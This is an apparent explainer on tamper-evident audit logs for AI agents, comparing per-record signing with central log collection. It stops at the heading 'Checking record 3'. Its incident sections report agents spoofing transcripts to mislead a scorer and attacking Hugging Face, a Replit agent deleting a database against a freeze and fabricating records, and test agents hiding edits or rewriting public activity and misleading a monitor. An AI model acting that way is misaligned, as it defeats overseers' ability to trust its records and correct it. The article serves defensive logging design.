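# Tamper-evident audit logs for AI systems: signing each record versus collecting logs centrally

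## What an AI audit log records and who might alter it

An audit log is a chronological list of records that lets people check later what a computer system did. In an AI system's log, each record describes one event, such as a prompt, a model's reply, a call to an outside tool or a person's approval. Such logs matter most for AI agents, language models that run in a loop and use tools to reach a goal. An agent can delete files, send email and pay bills, so after a mistake somebody has to find out what it did. The harness, the software that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls, usually writes the log. The operator, the organisation that runs the whole system, normally holds it.

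Operators commonly copy logs from many machines to one central service, a log aggregator, which stores and searches them. This keeps a copy away from the machine where the agent runs. But the aggregator's administrators, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts, may be able to change or delete the records. Operators can instead, or in addition, sign each record when the harness creates it, so that anyone with the right public key can detect a later change.

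### What goes into a record

An auditor does not need every internal state of the model. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the actions to which a rule might apply: tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals, and handoffs of tasks to other agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) has a longer list for security staff, which includes rejected incoming messages, permission checks, newly installed extensions, uses of stored passwords, and changes to the agent's memory.

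A record may be of little use if it leaves out details. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent calls a database, and the log records the call but not the query or the data that came back. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that puts eight things in each record: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it and their verdicts, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent drew on, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. Recording the proposal, the command and the effects separately is useful because a model can propose one action, the harness can run a slightly different one, and the tool can return an error.

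Sources disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out because reasoning traces vary between models and raise privacy and property concerns, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log them. Leaving out the reasoning makes little difference to establishing what an agent did, such as sending a payment, but it makes it harder to establish why.

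Ordinary tracing tools, which engineers use to find faults, collect less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for such tools, require recording the type of operation and the provider, and recommend fields such as token counts. Recording the full text of prompts and replies is opt-in, and the conventions warn that this text probably contains personal data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about audit logs, pointing out that a complete log, with its tasks, retrieved documents and access details, is itself a valuable target.

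*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum for what a log should record. It is a draft adopted by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The minimum covers the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action and the decision on it, the time and a linking identifier, the risk assessment behind the decision, and any later withdrawal of access. It leaves out the arguments, meaning the values that the agent passes to the tool, as Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A log could therefore meet the minimum without recording the amount of a payment or the recipient's name.

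### Who writes the log and who reads it

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote records in each one. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The best three kept append-only logs, which accept new records and refuse changes to old ones, but the harness still wrote them. Other systems that an agent's actions pass through may keep their own logs. In a hypothetical example Zhao uses for teaching, an agent logs the email it sent, an authorization server logs the permission a person gave, and a mail gateway logs the delivery.

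The people who read an audit log were not present for the events it records, and sometimes read it months later. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steered a customer to a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then found unsuitable. The bank's risk and compliance teams need to know which version of the model answered, with which settings, and who approved its release, so Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers recorded in the same trail as the technical events.

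Those readers work for the operator, but the log also has outside readers, such as a regulator, a court, or a business partner in a dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe two organisations that disagree about whether one had authorised what the other's agent did, and a third party who must settle the dispute without trusting either. Unlike a compliance officer, who can ask the log's administrator for help, the third party has to consider that the administrator may have altered the log.

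### An invoice in four records

Suppose a firm's agent handles supplier invoices. One run leaves these records:

| Record | Event | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads an invoice | File name, supplier, amount due |
| 2 | The payment passes a policy check | Rule, version of the rule, verdict "allow" |
| 3 | The agent pays 9,400 euros | Supplier's account, amount, the bank's reply |
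| 4 | The agent emails a confirmation | Recipient, text of the message |

### Hashes, signatures and message authentication codes

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one digit of a record gives a very different one, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same hash. Computing a hash takes no key, so a person who edits a record in a database can also compute the new hash and store it next to the new text. The hash helps only if the reader gets it from somewhere the editor could not change it. Hash chains and Merkle trees use hashes to protect a whole log rather than single records.

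A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer makes the signature with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it without the signer's help. If somebody edits record 3, the old signature no longer fits, and the editor cannot make a new one without the private key. However, a signature on record 3 is no evidence about whether record 2 existed, and a thief who has the private key can sign anything.

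A message authentication code (MAC) is a check value computed from the data and a secret key, and the same key is used to create and verify it. MACs work well between two machines that trust each other, but they are poor evidence for an outsider. The firm has the key, so it could have rewritten record 3 and computed a new MAC the day before the auditor arrived. The auditor also needs the key to check the MACs, and could then forge records too.

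### Changed, missing or false

A log has integrity if no one has changed its records since the harness wrote them, and this is the property that hashes, signatures and MACs address. A log is complete if every event that should have a record got one. A log with both properties can still contain a record that was false from the start, for instance because the harness wrote "allow" when no policy check had run.

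A log can pass a cryptographic check and still be incomplete. People overlook this, perhaps because passing the check makes a log look trustworthy in general. Zhao borrows the distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event has a record) from an international financial auditing standard. In the email case, the agent's log has valid signatures and records three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost a record, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor cannot determine which by checking the signatures again.

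An unaltered log may still be false. Dai and colleagues note that a hash chain or signature that the harness computes over its own log can establish only that the log is unchanged since the harness wrote it. Nian and colleagues reasonably call integrity foundational, because nobody can rely on a record that others may have silently rewritten, but integrity alone doesn't make a record reliable. An unaltered log may also be incomplete, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal of their system.

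A deleted record and a record that was never written leave the same gap in the log. A mechanism that protects the log as a whole can expose the deletion, because the deleted record was once in the log, but no protection of the log's contents can reveal that a record was never written. Deletion therefore counts here as damage to integrity, and completeness refers to what the harness wrote in the first place.

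The logs discussed here are tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a definition of a tamper-evident log as one in which later changes, deletions or gaps are detectable. A tamper-proof log would be one that nobody can alter, and no one can promise that without assuming limits on the attacker's time, skill and access. Zhao lists "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make, and says the "tamper-proof" part cannot be proved. If someone wipes record 3 from a tamper-evident log, the reader will know that a record is missing but will need a copy to recover the figure of 9,400 euros.

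Detecting tampering also requires someone to check the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, include this requirement in their definition. They assume an untrusted logger, which auditors repeatedly challenge to prove that old records are still present and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. Most agent software has not reached this stage. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two gave records any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

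### Four sources of damage

What someone can do to a log depends mostly on access, and much less on motive.

Software can lose log records by accident, using only the access it already has. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and saves no record of the reply or the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had lost tool calls, through this or one similar kind of rejection, in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, though no one had interfered. Logs also disappear during storage migrations, as one does in Zhao's constructed case. Some accidental changes are easier to detect than an attacker's because a faulty disk, for example, does not compute a new hash for a record it damages, as an attacker could.

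An insider with administrator rights can read, change and delete stored records, and can often change the settings that control which records are kept. The insider may act alone to hide a mistake or a theft, or may act on instructions. Bindschaedler and colleagues include the operator among those who may have reason to alter past records. A draft submitted to the IETF similarly objects that the operator can change any log it controls, and that no outside party attests to such a log.

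A compromised or misbehaving agent may be able to reach the log through the tools its harness gives it. Somebody else is steering a compromised agent, for example through instructions hidden in an invoice, while a misbehaving agent goes wrong without such interference. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious extensions or tools can overwrite, and their attempts at log tampering succeeded on three of four widely used agents. An agent that can only overwrite the file threatens old records, but one that takes over the harness can also control what new records contain. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a cybersecurity centre at the US standards institute NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

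An outside attacker must first break in, and can then do whatever the compromised machine or account allows. With an administrator's password, the attacker can do everything the insider can. The attacker may want to erase traces or, as *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes* (2012) adds, to alter records to implicate other users.

How far a log can be trusted depends on whether its records were written before or after a break-in. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) aimed to prevent an attacker who captured a machine from changing or destroying its earlier records unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the same distinction for agents, and do not guarantee that records written after a full takeover are true.

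### Seven attacks on the four records

| Attack | What happens to the invoice log | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | Record 3 now gives the payment as 4,900 euros | Integrity |
| Delete a record | Record 2 is gone, and the payment appears to have had no check | Integrity |
| Swap two records | Records 2 and 3 change places, so the payment appears to precede its check | Integrity |
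| Cut off the end (truncation) | Record 4 is gone, and the log stops at the payment | Integrity |
| Show two versions (equivocation) | The auditor receives a log with 9,400 euros, the tax office one with 4,900 | Integrity |
| Write a false record | The harness writes "allow" in record 2 although no check ran | Truth |
| Never write a record | The agent pays a second 9,400 euros and the log has no record of it | Completeness |

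Cutting off record 4 is harder to notice than deleting record 2, because no later record points back to it. The shortened log is identical to an honest one from the minute before the agent sent its email. Equivocation is even harder for a single reader to detect, because each version of the log can be flawless on its own. The auditor and the tax office will find the difference only if they compare their versions with each other or with a value both trust.

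Deleting record 2 can be useful even if it does not make the payment look improper. Zhao argues that a missing approval counts as a violation only when the log that should hold it is known to be complete; otherwise the auditor has to answer "undecidable". That answer may be enough for someone who wants to hide a refused payment.

The attacks also require different access. Editing, deleting or swapping records, or truncating the log, requires write access to the stored log, which an administrator has and an agent may have. Equivocation requires control over what each reader receives. Inserting a false record as the event happens, or preventing a record from being written, requires influence over the harness at that moment, which an administrator who controls only the central store does not have.

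## Central log collection and the threats it leaves open

Central collection changes who can damage a record and when they can do it. Large organisations rely on it heavily. According to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), the company centrally collected security logs from over 99% of its network devices and had set a two-year retention period for the audit logs of its identity infrastructure, the systems that check who is logging in.

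### The path of one record

Record 3 of the invoice log, which describes the payment of 9,400 euros, starts on the host, the machine where the agent runs. A small program on the host, called a forwarder, sends the record to the aggregator.

| Step | What happens to record 3 | Who can change, drop or invent it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The harness appends the record to a local file | The harness, anyone with administrator rights on the host, and the agent if its tools can write to the file |
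| Buffering | The forwarder holds the record in a queue | Anyone with administrator rights on the host; a crash or a full queue can also lose it |
| Forwarding | The forwarder applies its filters and sends the record | Anyone who can edit the forwarder's settings or stop it |
| Transit | The record crosses the network over an encrypted connection | People on the network can block it but not change it; a thief with the host's credentials can invent records |
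| Parsing | The aggregator splits the text into fields such as time, supplier and amount | Whoever writes the parsing rules, on purpose or by mistake |
| Indexing | The aggregator stores the fields so that staff can search them | The aggregator's administrators, and anyone using their accounts |
| Retention and deletion | The aggregator keeps the record until a set date, then deletes it | Whoever can change the retention period |

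An agent should not be able to write to its own log file, but it often can. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the software that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the software that processed input. An operating system normally separates those jobs, so that a program manipulated by a malicious message still cannot open every file. Without that separation, an instruction hidden in an invoice may be enough to give an attacker access to the log.

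Buffering also exposes records to loss and tampering. The forwarder must store records while the network is slow or the aggregator is down. Records in memory disappear if the host crashes, and anyone with administrator rights on the host can edit records on its disk. When the queue fills up, the software either discards records or makes the agent wait. OpenTelemetry's standard component for sending traces in batches discards them, which is sensible for fault-finding because one missing trace matters little. A firm that needs a record of every payment may prefer to make the agent wait, even though this delays payments.

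Most forwarders can send records over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. The aggregator proves its identity with a certificate, and the host can do the same. The two machines then agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt each message and attach a check value that works like a MAC. Somebody who controls a router between them can cut the connection, but cannot read the records or alter them unnoticed. Older set-ups that send logs as plain network messages, without encryption or confirmation of receipt, lack this protection.

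TLS protects a record only between the two ends of the connection. If someone changes the amount to 4,900 euros while record 3 is still in the queue, TLS delivers the changed record intact. The aggregator decrypts the record on arrival and stores it without anything from the TLS connection attached. Even a complete recording of the encrypted traffic would be no better evidence than a MAC, because the aggregator also had the keys. Many organisations also pass logs through relays that decrypt and re-encrypt each message, so a relay's administrator can alter records on the way. A certificate identifies a machine, not the program running on it, so anyone who steals the host's credentials can send records of events that never happened.

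Honest mistakes are likely during parsing. Suppose the harness writes the amount in the German style, as 9.400,00, and a parsing rule made for English text stores it as 9.4. If the aggregator keeps the original line beside the parsed fields, an auditor can find the error. Some set-ups discard the original to save space, which leaves only the wrong figure.

An aggregator can also fetch records from another company's service. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* describes an add-on that pulls activity logs from Microsoft's cloud into Splunk's aggregator. Microsoft's audit log holds only metadata about the use of Copilot, its AI assistant, so the customer's central copy contains no prompts. Staff who want the prompts must collect them separately through Microsoft's tool for legal investigations. However well the customer protects its central copy,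 that copy will lack anything Microsoft did not record or hand over.

### Records that software lost or never wrote

On 2 September 2024, some of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents (programs that forward logs, not AI agents) began to malfunction when uploading log data to the company's logging platform. In a preliminary review quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, Microsoft blamed a bug that surfaced when engineers rolled out a fix for another bug in the log collection service. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September, but its engineers didn't introduce a workaround until two weeks later. They periodically restarted the agents or servers, which only partly worked. A customer notice obtained by Business Insider gives 19 September as the end of the disruption. A Microsoft vice president told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had dealt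 with the problem by rolling back a service change.

The affected logs included sign-ins to Entra, Microsoft's identity service, alerts in its security product Sentinel, and the transaction history of a service that signs software for customers. Some of the data is permanently lost. Microsoft said the failure was unrelated to any security compromise, but if an intruder entered a customer's systems during that fortnight, the customer may have no record of the sign-in. The records were lost on the way to the central store, so no protection inside the store could have saved them. If the source machines had kept each record until the platform confirmed its arrival, Microsoft could probably have sent the missing ones again. Customers also had trouble identifying the gaps, because an hour without activity looks much the same in a log as an hour of failed uploads.

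A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 affected an earlier step, the writing of the record. On 4 July, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file, depending on how the user worded the request. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman says he was only generating audit records to test a product, and concludes that ordinary users could have caused the same gap by chance. An employee about to join a competitor could also have caused it on purpose, to read confidential files without the log recording the access.

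Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman calls the audit log empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a gap in the contents of the audit events, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. If the latter two are right, an investigator could still see that someone had used Copilot at a certain time, but not which file it had read. The word "falsified" in heise online's headline is too strong for an incomplete record, but for a hospital that has to know who opened a patient's file, such a record is about as bad as none.

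Microsoft rated the fault "important" and completed a fix in mid-August. It told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers, and it did not assign the fault a number in the public register of vulnerabilities, on the grounds that customers did not need to install anything. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Customers who had exported their audit logs to a central store therefore had exact copies of incomplete records, and most had no reason to suspect it. Signing would not have helped them, because a record with a blank in it can still carry a valid signature.

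### People who can delete records or switch logging off

An insider can destroy evidence by shortening a log's retention period, so that the system deletes the records on schedule. This method is discreet because logs routinely lose old records, so an expired record does not look suspicious. In 2021 federal prosecutors in New York charged Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer, with stealing data from his employer, a technology company. Sharp had administrator access to the company's cloud accounts and cut the retention period for certain logs to one day to destroy the evidence. The scheme failed partly because an internet outage at his home exposed the internet address he had been hiding. He pleaded guilty in 2023.

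Outside attackers do similar things once they have the access. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists both clearing logs and disabling a cloud account's logging. An earlier central copy may survive if an attacker clears a host's log, but once an attacker disables logging, there are no new records to copy.

Disabling a log should therefore leave its own record where the person who disabled it cannot remove it, but this does not always happen. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a test of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. Four kinds of administrative action that Microsoft documented as logged had left no record: changing how users prove their identity to the agent, changing the settings for its detailed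 conversation log, sharing the agent, and publishing a new version of it.

Somebody with editing rights could thus have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log, and the security team would have found no record of either change or of the conversations that followed. Datadog Security Labs describes this as a possible attack but does not report that anyone carried it out. Microsoft restored all four kinds of record by early October 2025, but two were missing again in November tests, including the one for the conversation log. They were still unreliable in March 2026, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault. Operators who depend on such records would do well to test them regularly by making a harmless change and checking that it appears in the log.

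The operator itself may also want to change a record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) considers people whose agents run on somebody else's infrastructure. Commercial tracing platforms such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect traces from inside the agent's process, so an operator with a motive could rewrite them before the agent's owner sees them. Figuera's argument rests on the operator's access and does not require evidence that any operator has done this, which would be scarce after a successful rewrite.

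### Agents that interfered with their own records

The most detailed evidence on whether AI agents tamper with logs comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During tests of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws on roughly 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

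Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness, which was impossible for many of them. The agents inferred from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had succeeded, but OpenAI had not built such a check. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR examined, their written reasoning was always about misleading the scorer, not people.

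Some agents falsified new entries. They took control of part of the system that carries out tool calls, so a transcript could show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents' preparations were also visible in the transcripts. More careful falsification would be harder to spot, and METR does not rule out that it missed some.

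The agents had no such success with existing entries. They could edit or delete log files inside their containers, the closed environments they ran in, but those files were not the transcripts that the investigators later read. Several agents realized this, and some deleted files anyway in case it helped. Others tried to force their container to reset, which would have wiped recent activity from the transcript, but METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July, the end of the period it studied. The older records were safer than the new ones, as on the captured machines that Schneier and Kelsey considered.

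Even so, the investigators could not be sure that their evidence was complete and unaltered. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because of container resets. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran their message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages significantly, but cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had continuously copied the messages to a separate store, there would have been less doubt.

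Other developers have reported attempts at concealment, but most did not involve the log. In July 2025 an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. According to AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, the agent then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data, and fabricated records. No one has published a formal investigation. The case is good evidence that an agent's own account of its actions cannot replace a log, but weaker evidence about log tampering.

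Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's safety, describes early versions that broke a rule and then tried to hide it. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, and took extra steps to keep the edits out of the project's change history. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, and Anthropic saw no clear case in the final version, though it says the rate may be higher in settings where concealment is a more obvious option. Programmers already trust change histories as logs, but a coding agent can normally write to them.

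The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar attempt in public. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. When somebody challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity on the site to make it look harmless. Anyone relying on the public page alone would have seen the edited version, but AISI had kept its own transcripts. Its staff could therefore review all 122 runs of the test, and they found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

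Such incidents do not regularly involve concealment. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, after a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. It found that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, but had never tried to hide evidence of what they did. Four cases are a small sample, and Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The assessment also suggests that an unaltered log can mislead its readers. One of the models had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning convinced an automated monitor, which would have missed the incident.

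### What a well-run aggregator prevents

Central collection guards against attackers as well as accidents, because an attacker can change or delete only the copies within reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues list a copy of the raw log, made elsewhere before the break-in, as one assumption that can support their own system. Suppose the forwarder sends record 3 within two seconds, and an intruder takes over the host an hour later. The intruder can wipe the host's disk, but the record of the payment is already in the central store. If the forwarder instead sends one batch a night, the intruder can change or delete any of the day's records before the batch goes out.

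The central copy helps only if the intruder's new rights do not extend to it. A forwarder needs permission only to add records, not to read or delete them. The aggregator's administrators should also have separate accounts, preferably outside the login system that covers the agents' hosts, because otherwise one stolen administrator password would give access to both. Assigning the two systems to different staff makes an insider's work harder, because the engineer who runs the invoice agent cannot delete the central copy of record 3, and the person who runs the aggregator cannot make the harness write a false one. They would have to collude to produce a consistent false history. But in a small firm the same person often does both jobs, and in a large one somebody can usually grant themselves whatever rights they lack.

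An aggregator can also raise an alarm within minutes if a busy host stops sending records, so an intruder who stops the forwarder to avoid leaving evidence still leaves some. The alarm works only for hosts that send records at a steady rate or send a regular signal to show that they are running. It does not catch an intruder who filters out only a few records.

Investigators benefit from having all the logs in one place. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse after the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Record. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts it should have covered, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was found only in August. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A log kept for only 180 days would no longer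 have held the January transcript. Microsoft made 180 days the default for its audit logs, up from 90, after Chinese hackers broke into the email of US organisations and agencies in 2023. Help Net Security notes that wider access to logs might have exposed that intrusion sooner.

Collecting logs centrally does little good if nobody understands what they show. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, saw that agents were using a software server as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July a second alert led them to a compromised server, which they took offline after preserving its storage. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the messages between agents. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging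 Face followed within days.

Central collection also concentrates the risk. One administrator's account may give access to the records of thousands of hosts, and one faulty update can interrupt log collection from all of them, as Microsoft's did. The usual solution is to keep a second copy in storage where even an administrator can't delete it.

### Write-once storage

Write-once storage used to mean optical discs or special tape. Today it is mostly a setting in a cloud storage service. The operator gives each file a retention date, and the service rejects any request to overwrite or delete the file before then. The strength of this protection depends on who can override the setting, which varies a good deal between modes.

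Amazon's S3 storage service has two retention modes. In governance mode, ordinary users cannot delete a protected file, but users with a special permission can remove the protection. This stops accidents and most insiders, but not an intruder who has obtained an account with that permission. In compliance mode, nobody in the customer's organisation, including the holder of the main account, can shorten the retention period or delete the file before it ends. According to Amazon's documentation, the only way to delete such a file early is to close the whole account. S3 also offers a legal hold, which has no end date and lasts until someone with the right permission lifts it. Microsoft's and Google's storage services offer similar protection. An administrator can change or remove a retention policy until somebody locks it, and can only extend it after that.

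Compliance mode would have prevented the one-day retention trick, at least for records already in the store. But if the harness accidentally writes a customer's medical details into a log, the operator cannot remove them until the retention period ends, and has to pay to store them until then. For that reason, many operators test a policy in the weaker mode first, and some never switch to compliance mode. An auditor reviewing a log in write-once storage should ask which mode applies and since when.

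Even the strict mode leaves gaps. S3 protects a particular version of a file, so a user may still be able to upload a newer version under the same name or add a marker that hides the file from ordinary listings. The protected version still exists, but readers have to know to request it. If the operator encrypts the files with its own key, anyone who destroys the key makes them unreadable without deleting anything. The searchable index that staff use to look up records is usually a separate, unlocked copy, so a change there goes unnoticed until someone compares it with the locked files. Aggregators also tend to collect records into larger files before writing them to locked storage, which leaves each record unprotected for some minutes after it arrives.

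This may be nearly enough for a firm that wants to satisfy its own auditors. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains combined with write-once storage sufficient for internal audit. Services such as AWS CloudTrail also add digest files that help customers detect changes to stored logs. An internal auditor can inspect the settings, question the administrators and check when the write-once lock took effect.

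Write-once storage does not check whether the records it receives are true. If the harness wrote "allow" in record 2 although no policy check had run, or if someone changed 9,400 to 4,900 in the forwarder's queue, the service will preserve the false record. The same applies to Copilot's blank entries and the commands that OpenAI's agents disguised. The operator also chooses which files to lock, so it could rewrite last year's log today and lock the new version. An outsider could detect this only from the cloud provider's upload dates. The operator could also lock two different logs in two accounts, then show one to the auditor and the other to the tax office, and both locks would be genuine.

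## Signing a record when it is created

Write-once storage protects a record only after it arrives. If the harness signs each record when it creates the record, checking the signature will reveal changes made on the way to storage, whether in the forwarder's queue, a relay or the aggregator.

### From event to signed record

For record 3, the payment of 9,400 euros, the procedure has six steps:

1. The harness fills in a set list of fields, such as the event, the amount, the supplier's account and the time.
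2. It replaces large or confidential data, such as the full payment order and the bank's reply, with hashes, and stores the originals separately.
3. It converts the record into a sequence of bytes, following rules that the verifier also knows.
4. It computes the signature, s = Sign(private key, bytes).
5. It attaches s and a key identifier, a short label that tells the verifier which public key to use.
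6. It writes the signed record to the log and passes it to the forwarder.

The fields in a record limit what its signature can later prove. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and signs a record of every call. Each record has one field for whether the tool ran and another for whether it succeeded. If a tool crashes halfway through a call, the program records that the tool ran and failed, because the call may already have had an effect, such as a bank transfer sent before the connection broke.

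When a record is written also matters, because a refusal logged only after the action is weak evidence that anything blocked it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which every record states whether it was written before, during or after the action. The format therefore requires a record before any payment by a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and expects another after it. However, the label is only the signer's claim. In the paper's worked example, a record marked as written before a tool call already contains the call's duration of 145 milliseconds, yet a signature on that record would still be valid.

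Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Cryptographic Receipts*, a lesson in a course for beginners, gives two reasons for hashing inputs and outputs. Hashing keeps private data out of records that may go to outsiders, and it keeps the records small. An auditor who needs the payment order gets the stored original, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the record. This works only if the operator has kept the original and both sides turn it into bytes in the same way before hashing. Sharif requires a hash of each tool call's parameters but does not specify how to write them out, so two correct programs could compute different hashes for the same parameters.

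Hashing also may not hide short, predictable data. If the hashed text is just an amount below 100,000 euros, to the cent, a computer can hash all ten million possibilities within seconds and find the match. Sharif's claim that nobody can recover the original data from a hash is too optimistic in such cases. The usual remedy is a salt, a random value that the signer adds to the data before hashing and reveals only to people who may see the data. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) includes salting as an option, with a salt of at least 16 bytes for each field. A receipt here is a signed record of one action that people can check outside the system that produced it.

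### Why the exact bytes matter

Sign and Verify work on bytes, not on meaning. Most agent software writes records in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and JSON allows many ways to write the same record. These two lines have the same content:

```
{"record": 3, "event": "payment", "amount": 9400.00, "currency": "EUR"}
{"currency":"EUR","amount":9.4e3,"event":"payment","record":3}
```

A signature covers a record's exact bytes, so it fails if those bytes change, even when the record is still readable. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) signed receipts saved as image files, then compressed, resized, cropped or screenshotted them. The signatures were valid on the untouched files but on none of the altered ones, though a person could still have read most of those.

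One solution is to keep the signed bytes unchanged. This is simple and reliable, but every program that handles the record has to preserve them. If an aggregator splits record 3 into fields and discards the original line, a verifier can no longer check the signature. The alternative is canonical encoding, a set of rules that gives every record exactly one byte sequence, so that a verifier can rebuild the signed bytes from the fields.

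The best-known rules for JSON are in RFC 8785, RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. They remove spaces between fields, sort the fields by name, and write numbers as the programming language JavaScript does. Both lines above become:

```
{"amount":9400,"currency":"EUR","event":"payment","record":3}
```

The harness can still store and send the record in any layout, because it needs the canonical form only for signing and checking. But the rules cannot undo a change to a value. If an aggregator turns the number 9400 into the text "9400", the bytes differ and the check fails, even though the change wasn't malicious. RFC 8785 also treats every number as a floating-point value, which can represent every whole number exactly only up to about nine quadrillion, so long account numbers should be text.

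*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) uses different rules. It puts the main fields in a fixed order and sorts only the fields inside the action's details alphabetically, which lets a program write and sign a record in one pass. Sahu advises against fractional numbers because different programs may write them differently, so it is better for a harness to record 940,000 cents than a dollar amount with a decimal point. The two schemes also define alphabetical order slightly differently, which can matter when field names contain emoji. Few logs have such names, but a verifier that used the wrong order would report an unaltered record as altered.

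CBOR is a binary format structured like JSON. It can store a 32-byte hash as 32 bytes, where JSON usually needs 64 characters. Its specification, RFC 8949, includes rules for deterministic encoding but leaves some choices to each application, such as whether 9400 and 9400.0 count as the same value. Bormann (2025), in *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)*, proposes common rules that general-purpose software could offer as a single setting. *dCBOR* (2026), a draft by Wolf McNally and colleagues, narrows the choices further, so that data with the same meaning always encodes to the same bytes.

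Canonical JSON is probably the better choice for most agent logs, because tool calls are usually in JSON already and an auditor can read the records in a text editor. CBOR suits small devices and very large logs. A log can also use both formats. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) uses canonical JSON for the record and a CBOR format for the signature around it.

Two formats can both use RFC 8785 and still differ on what to sign. The April 2026 version of Farley's draft said in one section to sign the canonical bytes and in another to sign a hash of them. A reader noticed the contradiction, and the current version forbids the extra hash. Microsoft's lesson presents its format as following Farley's draft but still signs the hash, so a verifier that follows the current draft would reject the lesson's records even if nobody had altered them. Operators can catch such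 problems early by checking some records with an independently written verifier after they have passed through the aggregator.

### Checking record 3

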